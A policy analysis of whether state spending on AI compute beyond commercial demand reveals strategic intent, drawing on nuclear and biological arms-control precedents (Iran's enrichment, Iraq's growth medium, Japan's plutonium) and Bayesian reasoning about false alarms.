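# AI investment beyond commercial demand as an indicator of strategic intent

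## What is the argument, and what does it borrow from nuclear policy?

Many technologies have both civilian and military uses, and governments have long tried to infer which use a rival intends. One method is to compare what a state builds with what its civilian economy can use. Nuclear analysts, for example, suspect that a country wants at least the option of a bomb when it enriches more uranium than its reactors burn, or enriches it further than any reactor requires.

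Observers can make the same comparison for artificial intelligence (AI). Companies and governments are spending large sums on computing facilities, the returns are uncertain, and armed forces want the results too. If a state pays for AI that no customer would pay for, an observer may suspect strategic intent, meaning an aim to gain military or coercive power over rivals.

### The argument in steps

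1. A capacity has a civilian purpose as well as a military one.
2. The civilian purpose needs only so much of it, or only a certain kind.
3. The state has built more than that, or something different in kind.
4. The surplus therefore serves another purpose, probably the military one.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that the civilian purpose needs only a limited amount. An observer can identify a surplus only by setting an upper limit on civilian need. The conclusion is also less specific than it looks, because "another purpose" includes every motive the observer had not counted as civilian, not only building a weapon.

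A search of preprints and the open web found no published test of this kind developed for AI. The AI version of the four steps combines ideas from arms control law, writing on dual-use technology and the economics of data centers, and no author appears to have defended it as a whole.

The argument is clearest for uranium, because reactor engineering limits how much enrichment a civilian program needs. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Matthew Wald wrote in the *Breakthrough Journal* after the American strikes on Iran in June 2025 that power reactors need about 3 to 5 percent, while weapons usually take around 90 percent. Iran had reached 60 percent, and Wald writes that it had no civilian hardware that needed uranium enriched to that level.

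Enrichment level describes the type of material a plant produces. The industry measures quantity in separative work units (SWU), which reflect the effort of separating the isotopes rather than the weight of the product. A plant can use the same yearly capacity to make many tonnes of reactor fuel or a small amount of bomb material. An analyst can therefore compare that capacity with both what the country's reactors consume in a year and what a bomb would take.

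### The same idea in treaty law

Two disarmament treaties include this comparison in their definitions. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germs and toxins only in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes in *The Biological Weapons Convention*. A vaccine laboratory can justify a few vials of a pathogen but would struggle to justify tonnes.

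The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar clause. Under Article II, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, calls this second condition the Principle of Consistency. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, explains that this objective element protects against abuse of the intent element. Any government can declare a peaceful purpose, but inspectors can check whether its stock fits the declaration.

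The treaty quantifies civilian need in one place, its definition of a chemical weapons production facility. The definition covers plants making chemicals that could serve as weapons and that have no permitted use above 1 tonne a year in the country concerned. It exempts plants with the capacity to synthesize less than 1 tonne. Capacity means how much a plant could make, based on its nameplate or design, regardless of its actual output.

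Two features of these clauses do not carry over to AI. First, the chemical treaty distinguishes lawful from unlawful uses, and it permits some military purposes as long as they do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare. No comparable treaty lists the forbidden uses of computing power. Second, under both conventions an unjustified surplus is itself a breach, even if no one can prove what it was for. A surplus of AI capacity breaks no such rule, so it can only be evidence of intent.

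### The AI version

Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips, which analysts count in chips, in operations per second or in the electric power the chips draw. Developers use compute to train models and to serve them. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and its size is the total number of operations. Serving, or inference, is running the finished model for users. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power supply. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put one year's spending on compute clusters by the biggest American technology companies at about $670 billion, or about 2 percent of US GDP.

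Three kinds of spending look most like a surplus. One is subsidized compute, where a government pays for chips, power or buildings, or rents out capacity below cost, and users take up compute they would not have bought at full price. The government's willingness to cover the difference suggests it values the capacity for its own reasons.

Underused data centers resemble an enrichment plant with more centrifuges than the country's reactors need, because both have capacity that civilian work doesn't fill. Occupancy is the share of racks or space that the operator has leased out or filled, and utilization is the share of chip capacity doing work. An observer has to distinguish the two because a fully leased data center can be mostly idle.

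Training runs with no path to revenue are the closest AI parallel to enriching uranium past reactor grade. If a developer spends heavily on a model, sells no access to it and has no plausible plan to earn from it later, an observer starts looking for a non-commercial user.

Each of these signs depends on whether commercial demand means what customers buy now or what they can reasonably be expected to buy over the life of the asset. A data center that is half empty in its first year exceeds current demand but may not exceed demand over its lifetime. Comparing capacity with demand is also harder for AI. A nuclear analyst can subtract need from capacity because both are in SWU per year, whereas an AI analyst has capacity in chips or megawatts and demand in dollars or users, and must make assumptions about prices and efficiency to convert one to the other.

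### Why an observer would want a sign

Inspecting AI hardware reveals little about its purpose, since the chips that serve a chatbot can also run simulations for a weapons laboratory. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), written at OpenAI, lists what an outsider would have to establish: how much compute a state has, whether that compute is used for foundation models (large general models that developers adapt to many tasks), whether the state is training or serving them, and whether the purpose is civilian or military. Most of this leaves some physical trace. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced chip-making machines, and a large training site draws power, consumes water and gives off heat that satellites and sensors might pick up. Purpose is much harder to establish, because chips also go into phones, games and finance, so a state has many plausible reasons for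 buying them.

The type of chip gives some clues about its intended use. Hickey points out that battlefield equipment tends to be designed more for durability and security than for speed, and will probably run on older generations of chips. But intelligence analysis and weapons research could use the same advanced chips as a commercial laboratory, and these uses would most worry an observer of large data centers.

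Models are no easier to classify as commercial or military. *Mind the Gap* (2024) describes commercial AI laboratories working with states and armed forces to fine-tune commercial models by training them further on military data. Hickey notes that fine-tuning costs far less than the original training. A state could therefore get a military model by fine-tuning a commercial one, and most of the spending would look commercial because the original training was commercial.

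Inspectors could in principle examine the work a data center is doing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how governments might regulate AI through its hardware, concludes that such monitoring between states is probably too intrusive to be acceptable with current techniques, and warns that even a visit to count chips might expose other secrets. Spending is easier to observe, because budgets, building sites and power connections are at least partly public, and this is the main appeal of inferring intent from investment.

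Misreading a rival's AI investment can do harm in either direction. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety or benefit make another feel threatened, and the other responds. Hickey, following the political scientist Robert Jervis, attributes this to the lack of any authority above states and to their poor information about one another. A government that mistakes a rival's commercial overbuilding for a weapons drive may accelerate its own program, which the rival may then misread in the same way. If the government instead dismisses a real weapons drive as a speculative bubble, it loses time that it may not be able to make up.

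### Strategic intent and its neighbors

Plenty of spending beyond present demand has nothing to do with power over rivals. A company may build early because it expects to profit from later customers. Governments also spend ahead of demand through industrial policy, which is public support meant to establish an industry. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020) cites a study of six general-purpose technologies which found that large, long-term government investment was necessary to speed up their commercial development. If that is right, years of subsidy without a commercial return are normal in the early stages of industrial policy.

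Prestige is another motive, and the space race is the usual example. A state may also want its own compute in case a foreign supplier cuts it off. In *Datacenter Delusions*, Leicht distinguishes four thresholds a country might aim for: serving specialized models at home, serving general ones, training narrow models and training frontier models. He finds that many enthusiastic buyers are not on track to use the resources they are amassing. This is a problem for the four-step argument, which depends on a surplus serving some purpose, because some governments may have bought chips without a plan.

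These categories also overlap. Nuclear analysts say a state is hedging when it acquires the means to build a weapon quickly without deciding to build one, and a hedge is partly insurance and partly a threat. In Wald's reading, Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent could serve a weapons program, shorten the path to a weapon if Iran later decides to build one, or give Iran the influence of a near-nuclear state. So even where the limit on civilian need is about as firm as it gets, the surplus narrows the possible motives but doesn't establish which one is right.

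A single project can serve several purposes at once, so finding a profit motive does not rule out a strategic one. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* argues that facilities like those President Trump announced with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in May 2025 may be both commercially attractive and strategically beneficial.

The size of an investment is not enough to establish strategic intent either. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* likens spending of about 2.2 percent of US GDP to the annual cost of the Apollo program. The American companies' spending on compute clusters comes close to that share, and they are private firms with shareholders. In a nuclear program, the state usually owns the enrichment plant, so it is responsible for any surplus capacity. An AI company may build for its own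 reasons while its government encourages it for different ones, so the observer has to decide whose intent the investment is supposed to reveal.

### The dispute over nuclear comparisons

Nuclear comparisons are common in AI policy, where people use them for two different purposes. Some want to copy the effort that built the bomb. In November 2024 the top recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) records this recommendation and repeated comparisons by the US Department of Energy. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a memo addressed to the president, urged "moonshot"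 programs on the same model. The executive order that launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, as quoted in the Hamiltonian Journal, calls the mission "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but the mission is a computing platform for scientific discovery. A foreign analyst who took the comparison literally would overestimate the mission's military content.

Others want to apply to AI the kind of controls that followed the atomic bomb. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have argued for an international agency on the scale of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has cited the IAEA as a guide.

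The main objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology and nuclear technology is not. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues this on three grounds. First, AI has uses across the whole economy, whereas the most consequential use of fission in world politics is the bomb. Second, AI has no input that governments can withhold as they withhold plutonium and enriched uranium, because chips can be smuggled and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Third, a nuclear weapon changes a state's position as soon as the state has one, while AI gives advantages gradually. The commentary accepts that a breakthrough to superintelligence might produce a similarly sudden change, but calls superintelligence an ambiguous and unproven concept.

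Some of these points weaken the argument from surplus more than others. Whether governments can withhold chips matters a great deal for controlling AI, but much less for interpreting what a rival has built. The breadth of AI's uses weakens the argument far more because it removes the ceiling on civilian need. Nobody can calculate how much AI an economy could use the way an engineer can calculate how much fuel a reactor burns. The argument is also weaker because AI's military value increases gradually, so observers have no threshold like 90 percent enrichment at which to become alarmed.

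A general reply to the objection comes from *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), which reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and found that much of their value does not require the two technologies to be alike. The comparison also supplies concepts and cautionary lessons, including the discovery that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This seems right for the surplus argument. An observer who borrows it from nuclear policy learns fairly quickly that it lacks a defensible estimate of how much AI capacity a civilian economy can use.

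## How reliable has the test been for nuclear and biological programs?

Analysts of nuclear and biological programs have often had an estimate of civilian need, which AI analysts lack, so their record shows how well the test works under fairly good conditions. The most complete case is Iran, where diplomats spent most of two years arguing over how much enrichment the country could use.

### Iran's "practical needs"

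In November 2013 Iran reached an interim deal, the *Joint Plan of Action*, with the E3+3 (Britain, France, Germany, China, Russia and the United States). The two sides agreed that a final settlement would let Iran keep an enrichment program "consistent with practical needs", with limits on its capacity, enrichment level and stocks. Negotiators then had to quantify those needs.

Iran claimed to need far more enrichment capacity than it had. In a speech on 7 July 2014, excerpted in the Iran Primer's *Latest on Nuke Talks* (2014), Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, then the supreme leader, said that the West wanted Iran to accept 10,000 separative work units (SWU). He said that his officials put the need at 190,000, although Iran might not need that much for another five years. Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, averaged about 0.8 SWU a year, according to Lincy and Milhollin (2025) in *Iran's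 Nuclear Timetable*. At that rate, Iran would have needed about 240,000 machines, and it had installed about 19,000. Hibbs (2014), in *Revisiting Enrichment for Bushehr*, gave the same figure of 240,000 and wrote that it did not "even remotely" reflect practical needs.

Nearly all of the claimed need came from Iran's only power reactor, at Bushehr on the Persian Gulf. In *Agreeing on Limits for Iran's Centrifuge Program*, Glaser, Mian and colleagues (2014) calculated that Bushehr uses 27 tonnes of uranium enriched to 3.5 percent a year, which takes about 100,000 SWU to produce. NuclearEnergy.ir, an Iranian outlet close to the government, put the figure at 190,738 SWU, according to The Iran Primer's *Iran's Practical Nuclear Needs*. The two estimates differ by a factor of nearly two, even though they are for a single reactor of known design.

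Iran's research reactors needed too little enrichment to make up the difference. Iran estimated that its Tehran reactor needed 830 SWU a year, and Glaser and colleagues thought the unfinished reactor at Arak would need at most 3,000. King's College London's *How big is 190,000 SWU?* (2014) called the 190,000 figure odd because it was too high for Bushehr alone and much too low for the 5 to 20 power reactors Iranian officials hoped to build. Twenty reactors like Bushehr would need about 2 million SWU a year.

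Russia had also already contracted to supply Bushehr's fuel until 2021, and *Iran's Centrifuges and Bushehr* (Hibbs 2014) cites a 1992 agreement under which Russia would supply it for the reactor's whole life. Iran had no license to make fuel assemblies of the Russian design, so it could not have used its own enriched uranium in the reactor without Russian cooperation. Bushehr therefore created no need for Iranian enrichment as long as Russia delivered the fuel.

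Iran answered that it could not rely on foreigners. It had owned 10 percent of Eurodif, a European enrichment consortium, and received none of the output. In 2009 it failed to obtain foreign fuel for the Tehran reactor and began making its own. These grievances are real, and they support having some domestic capacity even at a loss. But the forecast behind the 190,000 SWU has not come true. The Associated Press reported in June 2026 that Bushehr was still running on Russian uranium, five years after Iran had expected to need its own. This was not a fair test of the forecast, however, because the 2015 nuclear accord capped Iran's main enrichment plant at 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges until Iran stopped observing the cap in 2020.

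### Too small for a reactor, large enough for bombs

A weapons program needs much less enrichment than a power reactor. In one scenario, Iran Watch, a site that tracks Iran's weapons programs, estimates that enriching natural uranium to 90 percent for five weapons takes 19,463.8 SWU, or about 3,900 SWU per weapon. The last column below divides each yearly capacity by the per-weapon figure.

| Capacity | SWU a year | Share of Bushehr's need | Weapons' worth a year |
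|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's operating centrifuges, May 2014 (Glaser and colleagues) | 7,000–10,000 | 7–10% | about 2 |
| Iran's main production lines, May 2025 (Lincy and Milhollin) | about 47,000 | 47% | about 12 |
| Fuel for Bushehr (Glaser and colleagues) | about 100,000 | 100% | about 26 |
| Khamenei's stated need | 190,000 | 190% | about 49 |

Subtracting Bushehr's need from Iran's enrichment capacity would have shown no surplus in 2014 or in 2025. Iran drew suspicion because its plants were far too small to fuel its power reactor, much larger than its research reactors required, and the right size for a small weapons program. Glaser and colleagues estimated that the centrifuges operating in 2014 could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb in three to four months, starting from the 3.4 percent enriched uranium that Iran already held.

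If Iran had expanded its enrichment plants to match its civilian need, the mismatch would have disappeared, but the danger would have grown. A plant able to fuel Bushehr could make material for tens of bombs a year once its operators reconnected the centrifuges. A good fit with civilian demand is therefore evidence about why a state built something, but it does not limit what the state could do with it.

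A plant that cannot fuel its country's reactors is not, by itself, strong evidence of a weapons program. Hibbs noted in 2014 that Brazil's centrifuges, after several decades of development, met about 5 percent of Brazilian demand. Iran's plants could have met a larger share of Bushehr's demand than that, and Brazil has no nuclear weapons. States can build small, uneconomic plants to learn the technology or because they intend to expand later.

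Enrichment level gave a clearer result than scale because it did not depend on a forecast. The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran's uranium enrichment to 3.67 percent. Iran exceeded that limit in 2019, the year after the United States left the agreement, and reached 20 percent in January 2021 and 60 percent that April.

The Tehran reactor uses uranium fuel enriched to about 20 percent, so the dispute over Iran's stock at that level was about quantity. Glaser and colleagues judged in 2014 that Iran had already stockpiled enough to fuel the reactor for at least a decade. No Iranian reactor used 60 percent fuel, so the stock at that level could not be compared with a reactor's needs. *The immense cost of Iran's nuclear program* (Kasraie, 2026) recounts that France, Britain and Germany declared in 2021 that Iran had no credible civilian justification for either level.

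The enrichment level also matters because most of the work comes early. By Iran Watch's figures, producing enough material for one weapon takes about 3,900 separative work units (SWU) starting from natural uranium, about 1,200 from 5 percent uranium and only about 112 from 60 percent. Iran's 60 percent stock therefore needed less than 3 percent of the total work to reach weapons grade. By June 2025 that stock came to 440.9 kg, enough for up to 10 bombs if Iran decided to build them, according to IAEA head Rafael Grossi in AP's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026).

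### What the 60 percent stock did not settle

In March 2026, with Iran again at war with Israel and the United States, Grossi said that his inspectors had not found "elements of a systematic and structured programme to manufacture nuclear weapons". Dawn's *Atomic agency head says no proof of Iran nuclear weapons programme* (2026) also quotes him as saying that there was "no clear objective" for accumulating uranium at 60 percent. In a post quoted in Vakulyuk's *IAEA says no evidence Iran is building a nuclear bomb* (2026), he called the stock and the limits on access "cause for serious concern". These statements are compatible, because Grossi could rule out a civilian fuel program as the reason for the stock and still have no evidence that anyone was building a bomb.

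The IAEA's inspection rules allow for this kind of uncertainty. Alvira (2026) explains in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* that inspectors try to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons "or for purposes unknown" and do not have to prove that a weapons program exists. The agency's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations in June 2025, and Israel attacked a day later. Alvira warns against reading a finding of breach as proof of a secret bomb program.

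The best evidence that Iran once wanted a bomb was its work on the weapon itself. The IAEA found that Iran had a coordinated weapons program between 1999 and 2003. Lincy and Milhollin write that it included computer models of an implosion, detonators, high-explosive tests and a plan to fit a new payload to the Shahab-3 missile. In 2025 the agency also tied three undeclared sites to a structured program that ran until the early 2000s (UN News, 2025). Iran did this work before it could enrich uranium on any scale, so a comparison of its capacity with its reactors' needs would have missed it.

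The comparison also covers only the plants that outsiders know about. Iran built its enrichment plant at Fordow in secret, and other governments exposed it in 2009. Hibbs observes that states seeking the bomb have mostly used secret, dedicated programs and left their declared material alone. Lincy and Milhollin go further and say that no country has ever diverted material under inspection to build a weapon quickly. If they are right, a surplus in a declared plant is weak evidence of a bomb program, although it may indicate that a state wants other governments to know it could build a bomb.

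That is roughly the hedging interpretation, and a stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent fits it closely. Documents that Israeli intelligence took from Iran and revealed in 2018 also fit it closely. Lincy and Milhollin read them as showing that after 2003 Iran divided its program into open and covert parts and kept a team of weapons experts together. In mid-2024 the American intelligence agencies dropped their long-standing statement that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. That change raised suspicion, but it was not a finding that Iran had started the work.

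Others think Iran built capacity to trade it away. IPS's *Khamenei Remarks Show Both Sides Maneuvre on Enrichment* described about 9,000 centrifuges that Iran had installed but never operated, apparently as bargaining chips, and treated the 190,000 SWU figure as a reply to a Western negotiating move. King's College London likewise suggested that Khamenei expected the other side to negotiate his figure down. Iran's steps after 2018 also fit this interpretation. It broke the accord's limits one at a time over nearly two years and announced several breaches in advance, as a government might if it wanted the other side to return to the deal.

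Iran would behave in much the same way whether it was bargaining or hedging, because the stock is useful in negotiations only if Iran could plausibly turn it into weapons. The clearest way to distinguish the two would be to offer Iran good terms for giving up the stock, but a refusal would still be ambiguous, since Iran might doubt that the other side would keep its word.

Prestige probably explains Iran's attachment to enrichment better than it explains the choice to enrich to 60 percent. Glaser and colleagues write that Iranian policymakers believe the country sacrificed a great deal for the right to enrich, including money, scientists' lives and more than $100 billion lost to sanctions by 2014. NuclearEnergy.ir warned against making the program "symbolic and meaningless" and pointed to the thousands of scientists it employed. A government with those commitments would be reluctant to close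 its plants, but it could have kept them open while enriching to only 5 percent.

People also argue from the cost of Iran's nuclear program, much as they do with AI. Kasraie reports that Bushehr provides about 1 percent of Iran's electricity, though the country has some of the world's largest gas reserves. He quotes the energy strategist Umud Shokri, who says the program "does not appear economically rational" as a civilian energy project and that domestic enrichment has little economic justification when Iran can import fuel. Sweden and Belgium have run reactors on imported enriched uranium because it costs less than making their own.

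The cost argument supports the view that Iran's leaders wanted something besides cheap electricity. It is much weaker evidence that they wanted a bomb, because distrust of suppliers, national pride and bargaining would all lead to the same losses. Suspicion of the program also brought sanctions and isolation, which made it more expensive, so an analyst who treats that added expense as proof of bad intent is partly relying on the effect of earlier accusations.

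### After the strikes of 2025 and 2026

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and destroyed or badly damaged its known enrichment plants. Iran had declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

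A second war began on 28 February 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat reports in *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026) that the first strikes killed Khamenei and that American and Israeli forces hit nuclear sites again. The heavy fighting wound down in April without a nuclear agreement. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

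The agency reported on 13 November 2026 that it could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kg, or of 8,599.6 kg at lower levels. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* quotes Grossi's finding that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", but he did not report a diversion. Inspectors had sealed some 440 kg on their last visit, and Grossi said in April that they needed to go back and check (UN Geneva, 2026). In October he said he saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites.

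Before June 2025, outsiders knew the size of the stock but disagreed about its purpose. They now know neither with confidence, and any comparison of the stock with need has to use a figure that is about 17 months old.

### Iraq's growth medium

This kind of reasoning had its strongest success in biology. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's biological and chemical weapons and its long-range missiles. Iraq denied ever having had an offensive biological program. UNSCOM inspectors then looked at Iraq's imports of growth medium, the nutrient mixture laboratories use to grow bacteria.

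Hospitals use small amounts of growth medium to identify infections. UNSCOM told the Security Council in April 1995 that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of it in 1988 alone, while its hospitals reportedly used less than 200 kg a year. At that rate, one year's imports would have lasted the hospitals nearly two centuries, but the medium keeps for only a few years. Much of it had also arrived in large drums, although hospital laboratories normally buy containers of a kilogram or less.

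Iraq said that the Health Ministry had ordered the medium and that rioters had destroyed much of it after the war. UNSCOM could not account for about 17 tonnes and concluded that Iraq had probably used at least some of it to make biological agents. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing such agents in bulk but denied putting them into weapons. Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programs, defected that August, and Iraq then admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with anthrax, botulinum toxin and aflatoxin.

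The comparison was right about the program, but it came seven years after the imports and depended on inspectors with unusual powers. Even then, Iraq made its full admission only after a defection. A similar accounting gap later misled people. In January 2003 Hans Blix, who led UNSCOM's successor, told the Security Council that Iraq had left about 650 kg of imported growth medium out of its latest declaration, enough to produce some 5,000 liters of concentrated anthrax. After the American-led invasion that March, the Iraq Survey Group found no biological weapons stocks, and in 2004 it judged that Iraq had probably destroyed any it had held in 1991 and 1992. Although missing material had been good evidence of Iraq's activities in the 1980s, it was poor evidence that Iraq still had weapons in 2003.

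### Japan's plutonium

Japan has a much larger apparent surplus than Iran ever had, but it has built no weapon. The surplus is plutonium, which reprocessing plants separate from spent reactor fuel and which can be used in new fuel or bombs. Japanese planners chose reprocessing decades ago, when they expected uranium to become scarce. They also expected fast breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium than they consume, to replace ordinary ones. Uranium stayed plentiful, and in 2016 the government decided to close Monju, its prototype breeder. Few ordinary reactors have burned plutonium fuel since the Fukushima accident of 2011.

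At the end of 2024 Japan owned about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium. Roughly 36 tonnes was in Britain and France, which had reprocessed Japanese fuel under contract. The IAEA uses 8 kg as the amount from which a state could make one bomb, so the 8.6 tonnes inside Japan would be enough for about 1,000. Reprocessing also costs more than buying fresh uranium fuel. An analyst who knew only the quantity and the cost would have been more alarmed by Japan than by Iran. Some governments have professed alarm. In 2015 China's disarmament ambassador, Fu Cong, told a UN committee that Japan's stocks far exceeded its legitimate needs.

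Japan responds with its "no surplus" policy. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission, which advises the government, has held since the 1990s that the country will not possess plutonium without a specified use. Power companies publish plans for using theirs, and in 2018 the commission added that the national total should not rise above its level at the time, about 47 tonnes. Because the policy defines surplus as plutonium without a planned use, the stock still counts as needed even if the plan runs decades late. Khamenei's officials justified enrichment for the years after 2021 in the same way.

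Japan publishes its plutonium holdings every year under the Guidelines for the Management of Plutonium (IAEA document INFCIRC/549). Nine states agreed to the guidelines in 1997, including the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes. Each government declares how much separated civilian plutonium it has at reprocessing plants, fuel factories, reactors and other sites, and how much of its own plutonium is abroad. Governments also agreed to consider the balance between supply and demand, with an allowance for reasonable working stocks. The guidelines set no ceiling, so a state can comply fully and still hold far more plutonium than it uses.

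Outsiders have other reasons to believe Japan. IAEA inspectors have access to its plants, and for two decades the agency has concluded each year that all of Japan's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The surplus also has an ordinary explanation, which is that reactors were delayed and commitments to reprocessing are hard to cancel. Aomori Prefecture, for example, agreed to store spent fuel at the Rokkasho reprocessing site on the understanding that the operator would reprocess it, and has said that the fuel must leave if it isn't reprocessed. If Japan gave up reprocessing, thousands of tonnes of spent fuel would go back to power stations that have little room for it.

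Japan is a false alarm if the test is meant to detect weapons programs. The suspicion that Japan is hedging, by keeping the ability to build a weapon, is harder to dismiss. Shigeru Ishiba, a former defense minister who later became prime minister, argued in 2011 that Japan should keep its nuclear plants partly because they would let it build a warhead fairly quickly. Some Japanese politicians clearly value that option, but this does not show that Japan has its plutonium for that reason.

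### When a surplus is informative

The test was most reliable where civilian need was already known. Iraq had records of how much growth media its hospitals used, and no plausible increase in medical demand would have required 39 tonnes. The fuel needs of Iran's Bushehr reactor could also be calculated, but Iran could add the needs of reactors it had only planned, and Japan could do the same with planned breeder reactors. When planned demand is included, the estimate of need depends on how far an observer believes the plans.

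The test was also more reliable when there was a specific material to assess. Uranium enriched to 60 percent and growth medium in large drums were both further from ordinary civilian use than a centrifuge, which can serve civilian or military purposes. Iran's enrichment level was therefore more revealing than its enrichment capacity in separative work units (SWU).

Inspectors also need to be able to measure the material. They could weigh Iran's uranium until June 2025, and UNSCOM could add up shipments of growth medium to Iraq. In 2003 the figures for Iraq were old and incomplete, and people filled the gaps with what they already believed.

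The hardest condition to meet is that few innocent explanations remain. Iraq's account depended on a mistaken order and a riot, and UNSCOM had good reason to doubt it. Japan could explain a far larger surplus by pointing to reactors that were delayed or never built, and inspectors checked that the plutonium stayed where it was. Iran had no good civilian explanation for 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, but it could still have been hedging or bargaining.

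## How much can excess spending prove about intent?

Iraq imported far more growth medium than its hospitals used, and Japan has far more plutonium than its reactors burn, but only Iraq was hiding a weapons program. How much a surplus proves about intent therefore depends on how often states without military aims also have surpluses. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, can be used to calculate how much a surplus proves.

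### The arithmetic of a warning sign

Call a state innocent if it has no strategic intent. An observer starts with a prior, which is the probability of strategic intent before seeing any evidence. The observer also needs two rates: how often states with strategic intent build more than their customers need, and how often innocent states do the same. The rate for innocent states is the false-alarm rate. Under Bayes' rule, the new probability of strategic intent is the share of all overbuilding states that have it. In symbols, with S for strategic intent and E for excess spending:

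P(S | E) = P(E | S) × P(S) ÷ [P(E | S) × P(S) + P(E | not S) × P(not S)]

The vertical bar means "given", so P(E | S) is the probability of seeing excess given that the state has strategic intent.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 percent of states have strategic intent, and that 80 percent of those states overbuild, compared with 5 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 states, 80 of the 100 with strategic intent overbuild, as do 45 of the 900 without it. Of the 125 states that overbuild, 80 have strategic intent, so seeing a state overbuild raises the probability that it has strategic intent from 10 percent to 64 percent.

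Now suppose that 60 percent of innocent states overbuild during an investment boom. The overbuilders then include 540 innocent states as well as the same 80 strategic ones, so only 13 percent of overbuilders (80 of 620) are strategic. The state under observation may have built exactly the same data centers in both cases.

Analysts often express this with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here the ratio is 16 in normal times (80 divided by 5) and about 1.3 in the boom (80 divided by 60). Multiplying the starting odds by the ratio gives the new odds, so odds of 1 to 9 become 16 to 9 in normal times and about 1.3 to 9 in the boom.

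Better detection of strategic states would not solve this problem. Even if all of them overbuilt, rather than 80 percent, an observer in the boom would put the probability of strategic intent at only 16 percent. With the original 80 percent rate, moving from a prior of 10 percent to better than even odds requires a false-alarm rate below about 9 percent.

The table keeps the 80 percent rate and shows the observer's belief after seeing excess.

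| Prior | 5% of innocent states overbuild | 20% overbuild | 60% overbuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 4% | 1% |
| 10% | 64% | 31% | 13% |
| 50% | 94% | 80% | 57% |

In the boom column, a hawk who started at 50 percent ends at 57, and a skeptic who started at 10 ends at 13. After looking at the same data centers, they are still about as far apart as before. Anyone who is confident about a rival's intent during a boom probably bases most of that confidence on something other than the spending.

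An observer can reduce false alarms by defining excess more strictly, for example by counting only capacity that has stood idle for several years. Suppose that 30 percent of states with strategic intent and 2 percent of those without it meet the stricter definition. A positive result then raises the estimated probability of strategic intent from 10 percent to about 63 percent. But the test misses 70 percent of the states that have such intent, and the warning comes years late.

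Combining several weak signs may strengthen the case for intent only slightly. Three signs with the boom-time ratio would together raise belief from 10 percent to about 21 percent only if they were independent. Subsidies, empty data centers and unprofitable training runs may all result from the same optimism about AI, in which case the second and third add little to the first.

For AI, an observer has to guess these rates, because few states build on this scale and outsiders rarely learn for certain what a government wanted. Robert Jervis's work suggests that the guess for innocent states will usually be too low. His 1968 article *Hypotheses on Misperception* sets out ways in which governments misjudge one another. One is forgetting that a single piece of evidence can support opposing views, according to Wikisum's reading notes. Snyder's *Robert Jervis*, a 2000 overview of Jervis's career,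 describes another, in which people overestimate how far an opponent intends the harm its actions cause and underestimate how far those actions respond to what they themselves have done.

Jervis also suggested that people who are not hiding their intentions assume that others perceive them correctly. A government that subsidizes computing to promote growth might therefore see no reason to explain the surplus, which may make other states more likely to misread its intent.

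### Signals and indices

States also mislead one another deliberately. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Jervis divided the evidence an observer might use into signals and indices. Snyder describes a signal as something a state can say or do "on the cheap" whatever it really plans. An index is evidence that is hard to fake, either because faking it would cost too much or because it is too closely tied to the state's actual characteristics.

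A minister's promise that a new data center will serve hospitals is a signal, because a government that planned to train military models there could promise the same thing. The site's electricity use is closer to an index, because nobody can run a hundred thousand chips without power. But it is an index of capability and doesn't show what the chips are used for.

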